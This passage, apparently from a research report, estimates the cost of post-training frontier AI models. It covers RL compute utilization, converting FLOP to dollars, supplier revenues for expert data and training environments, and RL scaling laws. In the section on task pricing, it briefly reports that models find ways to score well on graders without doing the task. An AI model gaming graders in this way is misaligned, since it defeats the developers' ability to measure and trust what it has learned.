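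Some developers let training continue on rollouts from a slightly older version of the model. This keeps the training chips busy, but the generating chips are still idle some of the time. In one test by Gholipour and colleagues, the generating chips' idle share rose from 17 to 27 per cent when training could use rollouts up to two steps old.

Agents that use tools add further delays. Patel and AJ explain that a model can't take its next step until the environment responds, and that a single task on a computer desktop can take hours. Sending new weights to all the generating chips after an update also leaves hardware underused.

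Estimates of the share of RL running time spent on rollouts vary widely. Gholipour and colleagues measured 50 to 76 per cent, *RollPacker* (2025) gives about 70, *BatchGen* 60 to 80, and *APRIL* (2025), from the chipmaker AMD, more than 90. All four papers propose remedies for slow rollouts, which gave the researchers a reason to choose workloads where the problem is serious. None of the papers measured a leading laboratory's main run.

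The remedies recover some of this idle time. Gholipour and colleagues moved rollouts between copies of the model and stopped slow rollouts once enough of their group had finished, which shortened the whole training step by 21 to 22 per cent on long reasoning tasks. AMD's method starts more rollouts than the step needs and carries the unfinished ones over to later steps. Leading developers probably use similar methods, so their chips may be idle less often than these measurements suggest.

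### The conversion formula

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the formula that Epoch AI uses:

dollars = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The part in brackets is the number of FLOP one chip actually performs in an hour. Dividing the total FLOP by it gives GPU-hours, and multiplying those by the price per GPU-hour gives dollars.

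Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second, the 16-bit speed of an H800 or H100, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They assume utilization of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining and SFT, and 0.05 to 0.20 for RL. In their appendix, they give a lower range for RL, 0.01 to 0.10, and don't explain the difference. A utilization of 0.10 is near the middle of the first RL range and at the top of the second, so it may be too high for RL.

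DeepSeek-V3 falls within the pretraining range. Its pretraining took about 3e24 FLOP and 2.66 million GPU-hours, which works out to 32 per cent of the GPUs' peak 16-bit throughput.

The rollout measurements provide a rough check on the RL range. Of the 10 FLOP per token counted earlier, two go to generating the token and eight to learning from it and running the frozen copy. If those eight run at a utilization of 0.25, as in pretraining, average utilization over the whole RL run depends only on the share of time spent on rollouts. It is 0.16 if rollouts take half the time, 0.09 if they take 70 per cent, and 0.03 if they take 90 per cent. This ignores time spent on scoring and moving weights, but it supports a central value near 0.10 and suggests that Epoch's lower range is also possible.

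### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer uses 5e25 FLOP for pretraining and 5e25 for RL, on H100-class chips that cost $2 an hour each. Utilization is 0.25 in pretraining and 0.10 in RL.

- In pretraining, a chip does 9.89e14 × 0.25 × 3,600 = 8.9e17 FLOP an hour. The stage takes 56 million GPU-hours and costs about $112 million.
- In RL, a chip does 3.56e17 FLOP an hour. The stage takes 140 million GPU-hours and costs about $281 million.

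RL's share is 50 per cent in FLOP but 71 per cent in dollars, before any payments for data or environments.

The same arithmetic converts GPU time back into FLOP. If RL took as much GPU time as pretraining, as xAI probably meant for Grok 4, it accounts for 0.10 / (0.25 + 0.10), or 29 per cent, of the FLOP. The earlier figure of 17 per cent for Grok 4 is lower because it is based on xAI's prices, which imply that pretraining uses chips five times as efficiently as RL, rather than two and a half times.

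Utilization greatly affects the result. In this table, the first four result columns assume 5e25 FLOP in each stage at $2 an hour, and the last assumes equal GPU time instead.

| Pretraining utilization | RL utilization | Pretraining cost | RL cost | RL share of dollars | RL share of FLOP if GPU time is equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.20 | $187 million | $140 million | 43% | 57% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | $112 million | $140 million | 56% | 44% |
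| 0.25 | 0.10 | $112 million | $281 million | 71% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | $112 million | $562 million | 83% | 17% |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | $80 million | $562 million | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | $112 million | $2.8 billion | 96% | 4% |

The first row and the last two are the least likely. A team with good software would probably do well in both stages, and a developer about to spend billions on RL at a utilization of 0.01 would have a strong reason to raise it first. When the two stages use equal FLOP, a range of 56 to 83 per cent of dollars is wide enough for most purposes.

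The price of a GPU-hour doesn't affect RL's share of the cost if it is the same for both stages, but it may differ. Pretraining needs one very large cluster for months, whereas a developer can spread rollouts over several sites and use chips that would otherwise be idle. Patel and AJ knew of at least one laboratory that generated synthetic data on spare customer-serving chips at almost no extra cost. But a developer that runs short of chips may pay a premium. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company reported that $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute came under short-term commitments and cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term supply. In the worked example, if pretraining hours stay at $2, RL's share of dollars falls to 65 per cent when RL hours cost $1.50 and rises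 to 79 per cent when they cost $3.

### What a 1e26 FLOP model costs, and Anthropic's compute bill

The formula also gives an approximate maximum cost for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, based on its limit of 1e26 FLOP for them. At $2 an hour, that much compute costs about $225 million if it is all pretraining at a utilization of 0.25, and about $560 million if it is all RL at 0.10. Splitting the compute evenly between the two costs about $393 million.

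The cost could exceed this upper estimate. With RL at a utilization of 0.05 and a price of $3 per GPU-hour, it would be $1.7 billion. Anthropic also uses chips other than Nvidia's, with different peak speeds and prices.

Anthropic's total compute spending is far larger, at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Two other reports together give a similar figure of $9.8 billion. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, puts compute costs at 58 per cent of revenue, and Rijo puts revenue at $16.96 billion. One model at the 1e26 limit would therefore cost about 2 to 6 per cent of that quarter's compute spending.

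A company's total compute bill is therefore a very poor estimate of the cost of one checkpoint. An analyst can't use the gap between the two to infer how Anthropic divided its training between pretraining and RL, because the remaining spending also includes both. Nor is the gap a reason to doubt the 1e26 figure, since the company has many other compute expenses, such as serving customers, generating synthetic data, training larger or unreleased models, and running experiments. At all three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final training runs accounted for less than half of spending on research and development compute.

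Serving customers accounts for only part of the gap. Downing reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went to research and development, and estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. Research and development therefore took more than $4.45 billion, enough for about eight models at $560 million each.

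Timing also complicates the comparison. Developers pay for much of a model's training before its release, so Denain and Wu match each period's spending with models released a quarter later. Some of Anthropic's third-quarter spending presumably went to models released after that quarter or not yet released.

### Dividing the cost of a shared base model

Developers often make several releases from one base model. Some are trained directly from the base, while others continue from an earlier release. According to Patel and AJ, DeepSeek made a later version of R1 by continuing RL on the original, and OpenAI updated GPT-4o many times after launch.

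Suppose a base model costs $120 million. Release A adds $40 million of post-training. Release B continues from A with another $80 million, and release C starts again from the base with $60 million. The developer has spent $300 million, 60 per cent of it on post-training. The table shows three ways to assign that cost, with each release's post-training share in brackets.

| Method | Release A | Release B | Release C | Sum |
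|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge each release for everything that went into its weights | $160 million (25%) | $240 million (50%) | $180 million (33%) | $580 million |
| Split the base equally and charge only new post-training | $80 million (50%) | $120 million (67%) | $100 million (60%) | $300 million |
| Charge the whole base to the first release | $160 million (25%) | $80 million (100%) | $60 million (100%) | $300 million |

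The first method gives the cost of repeating all the training behind one checkpoint. It is the right starting point for valuing a theft, because a thief who takes release B gets the base model and both rounds of post-training in one file. But adding the three results together counts the base three times and A's post-training twice. Denain and Wu avoid this in their company totals by counting a shared base only once.

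An equal split suits a developer's accounts, though splitting by revenue or use may be fairer if one release is much more popular. Either way, a release's apparent cost changes when the developer makes another model from the same base, even though the release's weights stay the same. The third method shows how much each new release added to spending, which helps in judging whether an update was worth making. Comparing one developer's 25 per cent with another's 100 per cent is meaningless if they used different methods.

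### Common errors

- Treating a share of FLOP as a share of dollars. The implied GPU-hours may then fail to match the number of chips and the length of the run.
- Applying utilization to GPU-hours. A count of GPU-hours already includes idle time, so dividing it by 0.10 makes a $2 hour look like a $20 one.
- Confusing busy chips with fast ones. In *RollPacker*, utilization peaks near 80 per cent early in a rollout, but that figure measures how much of the chip's processing hardware is active. Putting 0.80 into the formula would make RL look cheaper per FLOP than pretraining.
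- Using the wrong peak speed. Denain and Wu raise the peak to 1.513e15 FLOP per second for a model trained with 8-bit numbers, which cuts the estimated cost by about a third at the same utilization. Chipmakers also advertise a peak for sparse arithmetic, which skips some of the numbers and is twice as fast on paper. Testing the inputs on a run with known GPU-hours, such as DeepSeek-V3's, will usually expose a mismatch.
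- Counting questions or successful attempts when the developer paid for every rollout. In that case the estimated cost stays the same when the group size goes from 8 to 64.
- Charging a shared base in full to every release and then adding the releases together. The total comes out higher than the developer's actual training bill, as with the $580 million above.
- Leaving out the 3,600 seconds in an hour. Pretraining in the worked example would then cost $404 billion.

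## Pricing preference data, expert work and training environments

Besides chip time for post-training, developers pay people to compare answers, pay experts to write tasks and grading rubrics, and buy the software environments in which models train. These are sold in different units and at very different prices. Several large suppliers now sell all of them, so a supplier's total revenue doesn't show what a developer bought.

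AI developers mostly buy preference data, expert work and training environments under private contracts. The public figures come from interviews, job advertisements, leaked financial documents and the suppliers' own statements, and they are much less precise than the GPU-hour figures in technical reports.

### Unit prices

Public prices are mostly for hours of work or finished tasks, so the price of a preference comparison has to be estimated from contractors' pay. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) gives some rates at Mercor, an American company that recruits contractors to produce training data. Contractors told Forbes in late 2025 that a project involving Meta's short videos had paid $21 an hour, and that Mercor then invited them to another at $16. Mercor disputed the reporting. Mercor also advertised $70 to $80 an hour for lawyers with at least two years of practice in China.

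Mercor passes on about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, so a developer pays it roughly $1.50 for each dollar a contractor receives. If an ordinary contractor makes six to twelve comparisons an hour, each one costs the developer about $2 to $5. A lawyer closely reading two long answers for each comparison might make two to four an hour, at $26 to $60 each. These speeds are guesses, but expert comparisons would still cost much more than ordinary ones even if the guesses were quite far off. A million comparisons would cost a few million dollars from ordinary contractors and tens of millions from lawyers.

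Expert-written tasks take longer. At Mercor, one contractor writes a task and another approves it or sends it back. A typical task has a prompt, any files the model needs, and a rubric. Some tasks also need working software. For one set of coding tasks that Mercor made with the coding company Cognition, an engineer had to write 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system logs, hide 10 to 20 lines of fault symptoms among them, and set up the chat records, monitoring tools, container and reference repair.

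The best public prices for RL tasks come from Barber and Denain, who heard from 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories in early 2026. Several agreed on $200 to $2,000 per task. One founder had heard of $20,000, but only rarely, for especially complex software engineering. At $105 to $120 per billed hour, the usual range would buy about two to 19 hours of a lawyer's time. Josh Bersin's *Handshake Acquires Uplimit* puts pay for the deepest skills as high as $300 an hour, and at that rate $2,000 would buy less than seven hours.

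Each useful task costs more than the price per delivered task, because some delivered tasks are unusable. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that graders need many rounds of checking, because models find ways to score well without doing the task. They also wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time. If half the delivered tasks are unsound, too hard or too easy, the price per useful task is double the price per delivered task.

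Environments last longer than tasks, since a developer buys an environment once and reuses it for later models. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds for its ChatGPT Agent. Three hundred copies at that price would cost $6 million. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

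One copy of an office application may support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds only one. Spread over 200 tasks, a $20,000 website adds $100 to the cost of each, and a $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,500, which could be more than the expert's work on the task costs.

| Purchase | Price to the developer | Date | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison by an ordinary contractor | $2–5 | Late 2025 | Derived from disputed pay rates, at 6–12 an hour |
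| Comparison by a lawyer | $26–60 | By September 2026 | Derived from an advertisement, at 2–4 an hour |
| Hour of a lawyer's work | $105–120 | By September 2026 | Advertised pay plus Mercor's average markup |
| RL task with its grader | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 | Early 2026 | Interviews by Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | January 2026 | Industry research by Kourabi and Patel |
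| Copy of a complex product | About $300,000 | Early 2026 | One interviewee of Barber and Denain |
| Contract with an environment vendor | Often six or seven figures a quarter | Early 2026 | Interviews by Barber and Denain |

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal for training tasks costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. The buyer pays the extra to keep the tasks from rivals, and the tasks are no better for training. The non-exclusive price, where a seller offers one, is therefore the better starting point for estimating replacement cost.

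### The report that Anthropic might spend $1 billion

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. The article was about teaching models to use office software such as Salesforce and Zendesk. It doesn't establish how much Anthropic went on to spend.

*RL Environments for Agentic AI*, from the venture capital firm Wing VC, gives a much lower figure. It estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with vendors of coding and computer-use environments, and describes Anthropic as apparently the largest buyer of both.

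Contract sizes fit the lower figure better. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies. Twelve vendors paid $1 million a quarter each would receive a total of $48 million a year. For the total to reach $1 billion, each would need about $21 million a quarter, well above the usual contracts.

The two figures may also cover different things. Mercor, Surge and other large data companies now sell environments too, and a $1 billion budget might include experts' work on tasks, in-house engineers or areas such as biology. A reasonable high case is $1 billion for one large laboratory, and a reasonable low case is tens of millions of dollars for its specialist vendors alone.

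### Mercor's accounts

Mercor is the best-documented supplier because reporters obtained its financial documents. According to The Information, it had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025. About 91 per cent of the revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of foundation models, a category that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

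*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays further reporting by The Information that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors and that its gross margin rose from about 27 per cent in 2025 to 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The article wrongly presents the 70 per cent as year-on-year growth. An analyst who relied on it would mistake $361 million for half a year's revenue and double it.

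Mercor's gross revenue is the right measure of a developer's costs. Sacra explains that it is what customers spend before Mercor pays its experts. Of each $100 a developer spends, about $67 goes to the experts and $33 is left for Mercor's staff, software, other costs and profit. Counting only the $33 would leave out most of the developer's cost.

Mercor also said its annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, had passed $2 billion in June. At that rate, June would have brought in about $167 million, which leaves $447 million for the previous five months, or about $89 million a month. Payments to contractors suggest a similar monthly figure. 周 reports that they had passed $14 million a week by May, and if that was two thirds of revenue, Mercor was taking in about $91 million a month. June therefore seems to have been exceptional or the start of a sharp rise. Doubling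 the half-year revenue gives $1.2 billion, and using $2 billion instead would overstate the half-year's rate of spending by more than 60 per cent.

The May figures also show that advertised hourly rates are a poor guide to average pay. With more than 30,000 contractors active each week, average weekly pay was roughly $470, or about six hours' work at a lawyer's rate. Most contractors presumably work few hours, earn much less per hour, or both.

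Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* in November 2026 that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. The round included a purchase of employees' shares, and Mercor didn't disclose how much of the money was new capital (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). The valuation is about 16 times Mercor's annualized first-half revenue. It reflects investors' hopes for future business, much of it outside AI laboratories, and doesn't measure what anyone has spent on data. Investors can pay even more for growth. The headline of The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* compares that valuation with just $30 million in orders.

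### The other large suppliers

Handshake began as a job site for graduates and entered AI training in 2025. The Information reported in 2026 that Handshake's annualised gross revenue from this work was almost $1 billion, up from $550 million in January and no more than $10 million one year before the report. Handshake's June job advertisement, *Software Engineer I, Annotations* (2026), gives the same run rate and says the company pays about $60 million a month to more than 30,000 people. That is 72 per cent of revenue, close to Mercor's two thirds, so a markup of about half on contractors' pay seems typical of both firms.

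Surge AI has never published accounts. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Reuters, put its annual revenue above $1 billion in mid-2025. Kourabi and Patel thought its annualized revenue was near $1 billion in January 2026. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives $1.4 billion for 2025. These figures differ enough to affect an estimate based on them, and the $1.4 billion figure has a weaker source.

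Scale AI was once the main contractor. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025) puts Scale's 2024 revenue at $870 million, and Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion. Both figures are poor guides to current spending, because Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale in 2025 and several laboratories then mostly stopped using it to keep their data from a competitor. TBPN Digest also reports that Surge charged two to five times Scale's rates, so revenue is no guide to the number of tasks either.

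| Supplier | Revenue | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 | Financial documents seen by The Information |
| Handshake, AI training only | Nearly $1 billion a year | Run rate, mid-2026 | The Information's sources and the company's advertisement |
| Surge AI | $1 billion to $1.4 billion | 2025 and start of 2026 | Outside estimates |
| Scale AI | $870 million to over $1.4 billion | 2024 | Outside estimates |

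Turing, which supplies software engineers and builds copies of websites, belongs in the same group, but the estimate below excludes it for lack of a comparable revenue figure. Smaller firms are growing too. OOAK, a Paris startup that sells AI labs real business records for training agents, has passed a $100m revenue run rate (Dina, 2026).

### From supplier revenue to the cost of one model

Estimating the cost of one model from these totals requires removing spending unrelated to post-training, working out one developer's share of the rest, and dividing that share among the developer's releases. The estimate below is for a large laboratory in 2026. Revenue figures come from the sources above where possible, but most other inputs are assumptions.

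The low case assumes annual revenue of $1.2 billion for Mercor, $1 billion for Surge and $0.8 billion for Handshake, which is about midway between Handshake's January and mid-year run rates. The high case uses $1.4 billion for Surge, $1 billion for Handshake and $1.8 billion for Mercor. The Mercor figure assumes that its run rate rises steadily from $2 billion in June to the $2.8 billion it forecast for December, according to 茄子.

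Mercor sells to banks and software companies as well as to AI laboratories. Both cases apply its 91 per cent laboratory share to all three suppliers.

**Evaluation.** Laboratories buy some tasks to test models rather than train them. An employee of an environment startup told Barber and Denain that RL accounted for perhaps 10 to 20 times as much demand as benchmarks, which would make testing 5 to 9 per cent of the total. Testing may be a larger share of the business of companies that sell expert work, so the cases remove 30 and 10 per cent to exclude it.

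According to 周, Mercor once recruited more than a thousand engineers for model developers through Scale. With this kind of subcontracting, a laboratory's payment appears in Scale's revenue, and part of it appears again in Mercor's. The low case subtracts 10 per cent for such double counting, and the high case subtracts nothing.

The suppliers don't publish sales by customer, so the cases assume that one laboratory accounts for 15 or 30 per cent of their sales. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic but uses fewer vendors. Customers can also stop buying abruptly, as Meta did when it paused its work with Mercor after a security breach.

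The low case adds $50 million for environments from specialist vendors, and the high case adds the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed. In-house teams add $30 million in the low case (100 people at $300,000 each) and $250 million in the high case (500 people at $500,000 each). OpenAI is building such a team partly to avoid suppliers' margins, so a fall in its outside purchases wouldn't necessarily mean it was spending less on people.

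| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the three suppliers | $3.0 billion | $4.2 billion |
| From AI laboratories (91%) | $2.73 billion | $3.82 billion |
| After removing evaluation | $1.91 billion | $3.44 billion |
| After removing double counting | $1.72 billion | $3.44 billion |
| One laboratory's share | $260 million | $1.03 billion |
| With specialist environment vendors | $310 million | $2.03 billion |
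| With in-house staff | $340 million | $2.28 billion |
| Per release, with 8 or 3 releases a year | $42 million | $760 million |

The high case is 18 times the low case. Much of the gap comes from the number of releases and the $1 billion for environments, so better information about either would narrow the range more than another estimate of Surge's revenue. The high case may count some spending twice, because Anthropic could spend part of that $1 billion with Mercor or Surge.

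Releases share data as well as a base model, so a single checkpoint may have been trained on nearly everything the laboratory bought that year. Counting all of those purchases toward the checkpoint's cost gives $340 million to $2.28 billion, before adding data from earlier years. Some of this cost belongs to mid-training if the analyst counts mid-training separately, because laboratories also use successful rollouts from their environments in that stage.

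### Whether synthetic data is replacing people

AI feedback is far cheaper than human feedback for simple comparisons. At the Grok 4 prices given earlier, a comparison in which an AI judge reads 2,500 tokens and writes 500 would cost 1.5 cents, compared with $2 to $5 for a person. A developer that trusts the judge has little reason to pay people for millions of routine comparisons.

Developers can also make coding tasks automatically. According to Kourabi and Patel, SWE-rebench, a collection of Python tasks, began with 450,000 proposed changes to public code. A language model worked out how to install each project, and software then ran its tests in a container. A task qualified only if at least one test failed before the original programmer's repair, every failing test passed after it, and the repair broke nothing else. After filtering, 21,336 tasks remained, about 5 per cent of the starting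 number. Another method, SWE-smith, plants bugs in working code and keeps those that make a test fail.

DeepSeek shows why a developer with a small budget would want to produce its own training tasks rather than buy them. It trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. Comparable tasks from a vendor, at $200 to $2,000 each, would have cost $4.9 million to $49 million. The minimum post-training compute estimated earlier for V3.2, 267,000 GPU-hours, costs about $534,000 at $2 an hour. Even if the true compute was three times that minimum, buying the tasks would have cost more than the compute. DeepSeek also generated environments for other kinds of work, and Cursor greatly increased its use of synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5. Neither company could easily have bought so many tasks from experts.

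However, these methods still depend on human work. Programmers wrote the code, repairs and tests behind the GitHub tasks, but the developer didn't have to pay them. Public code covers only some of what models need to learn. Kourabi and Patel believe demand for private code is strong enough for buyers to acquire failed startups for their repositories, and OOAK's customers pay for business records that no public archive contains.

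In fields where a program can't check the answer, AI has taken over more of the grading than of setting the standards for a good answer. Mercor told TIME that AI graders agreed with human reviewers 89 per cent of the time on its own benchmark, APEX, but experts had written the rubrics. Some companies are trying to have models write the rubrics too. Kourabi and Patel found that, as of January 2026, laboratories still focused on material from people.

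Part of the suppliers' growth is business that Scale lost, so it is weaker evidence against replacement than it looks. Scale and Surge took in about $1.9 billion to $2.4 billion in 2024. The estimate above for Mercor, Surge and Handshake in 2026 is $3 billion to $4.2 billion, or about 1.3 to 2.2 times the 2024 total. Mercor and Handshake each grew far faster than that. The comparison leaves out Turing, the environment startups and whatever remains of Scale's business, so the whole market may have grown faster.

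Spending on chips has grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI's rate comes to ninefold in two years. Spending on human data would have grown less than fivefold even if the omitted suppliers doubled the 2026 total and had sold nothing in 2024.

AI is replacing people in routine comparisons and in coding tasks that software can check, while laboratories spend more in total on people for work that is harder to automate. Mercor seems to be preparing to make software a larger part of its business. In July it bought Deeptune, which builds RL environments (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*), and it expects its gross margin to reach 46 per cent next year. If it does, contractors will receive a smaller share of each dollar that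 laboratories spend with Mercor, though raising prices could have the same effect without any automation.

### Whether people or chips cost more

The price of a single task can be close to the cost of the computing used to train on it. Mechanize, which sells RL tasks, argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that the computing for each task would soon cost a few thousand dollars. It uses Grok 4's price of $15 per million output tokens and expects attempts to grow from about 100,000 tokens to 500,000 within a year, at which point each attempt would cost $7.50. With 64 attempts in each of five passes, the computing would cost $2,400, so a task bought for $200 to $2,000 would account for 8 to 45 per cent of the combined cost.

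Mechanize has an interest in making expensive tasks look worthwhile, and it prices computing at what xAI could charge customers, which is probably more than the chips cost to run. With shorter attempts or cheaper computing, an expensive task could easily cost more than the rollouts. But a developer can reuse the task for the next model and pay only for more computing.

Company budgets show more clearly that labs spend more on chips than on data and expert work. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* reports that OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025. Mercor and Surge together took in at most about $1.8 billion that year. Even if OpenAI had bought everything they sold, its expected training spending would have been five times that amount. The $9 billion includes pretraining, but OpenAI was only one of their many customers. The Energy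 Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) reports audited figures showing that OpenAI spent roughly $19 billion on research and development that year, including staff.

According to its accounts, Anthropic spent more than $4.45 billion on compute for research and development in the first half of 2026. Half of the annual estimate for one laboratory's human data and environments is $170 million in the low case and $1.14 billion in the high case, or less than 4 per cent and less than 26 per cent of that compute spending. Human data and environments would cost more than compute in post-training only if post-training used less than 4 per cent of Anthropic's research compute in the low case, or less than about a quarter in the high case. That is very unlikely in the low case but can't be ruled out in the high case.

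Comparing the cost of human data with that of only the final training run can give the opposite answer. The RL run in the earlier worked example cost $281 million, while the estimate for human data per release goes up to $760 million. But researchers also use that data in experiments and abandoned runs, so a fair comparison includes the cost of computing for those too.

On this evidence, chips probably account for most of the cost of post-training at the largest laboratories. A developer with DeepSeek's compute budget would spend more on expert tasks at market prices than on chips, which gives it a strong reason to generate the tasks automatically.

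## Judging whether the share will keep rising

In the first half of 2025, the highest RL share reported by a developer that pretrains its own models rose from 3.6 per cent to about 50 per cent of GPU-hours. The share can't keep rising at that pace, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. If RL starts at 1 per cent of the cost of pretraining, three tenfold increases in RL spending raise its share of the total from 1 per cent to 9, then 50, then 91. Each increase also costs far more than the one before. Raising RL spending from a tenth of pretraining's cost to the same amount as pretraining increases the total training bill by 82 per cent, and the next tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5.

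A developer will pay for that last step only if extra money spent on RL improves the model more than the same money spent on pretraining. A forecast of the share therefore depends on how quickly returns to each stage diminish.

### How the returns to RL flatten

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to measure what extra RL compute achieves. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems and tested the model on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

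R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R_0 is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts with a pass rate of 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.60, a B of 1 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 0.40 after 10,000 hours, 0.56 after 100,000 and just under 0.60 after 1,000,000. At $2 an hour, the first 10,000 hours cost about $1,000 for each percentage point gained. The next 90,000 cost about $11,000 a point, and the last 900,000 cost more than $550,000 a point.

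To test whether such curves can predict results, the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the results of the second half. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours matched the results up to 45,000 hours. However, these predictions cover only a twofold or threefold increase in compute. The RL run in the earlier worked example took 140 million GPU-hours, 1,400 times as many as the longest run in the study.

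The formula applies to one model and one set of training data, and developers can raise the ceiling by changing either of these or the training method. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Raising the limit on the model's output from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. The larger Llama 4 Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. Progress also flattens partly because no model can solve more than 100 per cent of a fixed set of problems.

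A developer whose curve has flattened can therefore stop, buy harder tasks, move to a new field or start again from a better base model. RL spending can keep growing as long as there are new tasks worth learning, but spending on people and environments has to grow with it.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, give some idea of how far a set of tasks can go. They ran RL on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, with more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They fitted a power law to the failure rate L:

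log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N_0 / N)

N is the number of parameters, C is compute, and E(N) sets the starting level for each model size. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the failure rate by the same proportion, which would be 21 per cent if k were 0.1. Larger models learn faster because k rises with N, but k levels off towards K_max. The team found that the benefit of size shrank above 32 billion parameters.

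This power law has no ceiling short of a perfect score, unlike the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted. The two curves look similar over the middle of a run and differ most at very large budgets, where neither team has data. Khatri and colleagues also tried power laws and found the S-shaped curve more stable.

Tan and colleagues also found that a developer can reuse problems. For a fixed amount of training, showing the model each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, though 100 times led to overfitting. Training on mathematics improved results on unseen mathematics problems, but it barely helped with code or science and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. A developer that wants a model to be good at many kinds of work therefore probably has to pay for RL in each of them, which is a reason to expect RL budgets to keep growing.

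### The best split between the two stages

Neither of these teams varied the amount of pretraining in its main experiments. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026) reports experiments that did, using chess because small models can learn it. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then fine-tuned the models on synthetic reasoning written as sequences of possible moves, and ran RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

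From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the team derived a joint law:

R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T) × (log10 C_RL − log10 C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles that the model solves in one attempt, and C_RL is the RL compute in FLOP. C_ref is a fixed reference level of 1e20 FLOP. The first term, f, is the value of R at that level, which depends on L_pt, the loss at the end of pretraining. The second term adds g for each tenfold increase in RL compute, and g depends on the number of parameters, N, and more strongly on the number of pretraining tokens, T.

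Under this law, pretraining raises the score at a given amount of RL and makes each further increase in RL more productive. Spending on either stage therefore makes spending on the other more worthwhile, so a breakthrough in one is also a reason to spend more on the other.

The team combined the law with a standard formula for pretraining loss and searched for the best way to divide each budget. The best RL share rose from about 20 per cent of FLOP for a model of 50 million parameters to 28 per cent for one of 680 million. RL's share also rose in the actual training runs, from 5 to 32 per cent of compute in the best runs of the 20-million-parameter model as the budget grew. With a small budget, the base model is too weak for RL to improve it much. Once the base model is good enough, further pretraining brings smaller gains and RL becomes the better use of compute.

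A straight line through the 20 and 28 per cent figures, plotted against the logarithm of model size, reaches about 50 per cent at a trillion parameters. That looks plausible next to Grok 4, but it is a coincidence, for several reasons:

- The largest budget in the search was 1e21 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of 1e26. Even within the experiment, prediction got harder at the top. When the team left out all the 680-million-parameter runs and predicted them from the smaller models, the typical error was 0.048, about three times the error for the other sizes.
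- The law has no ceiling. It approximates the middle of an S-shaped curve by a straight line, so it must fail once RL begins to saturate.
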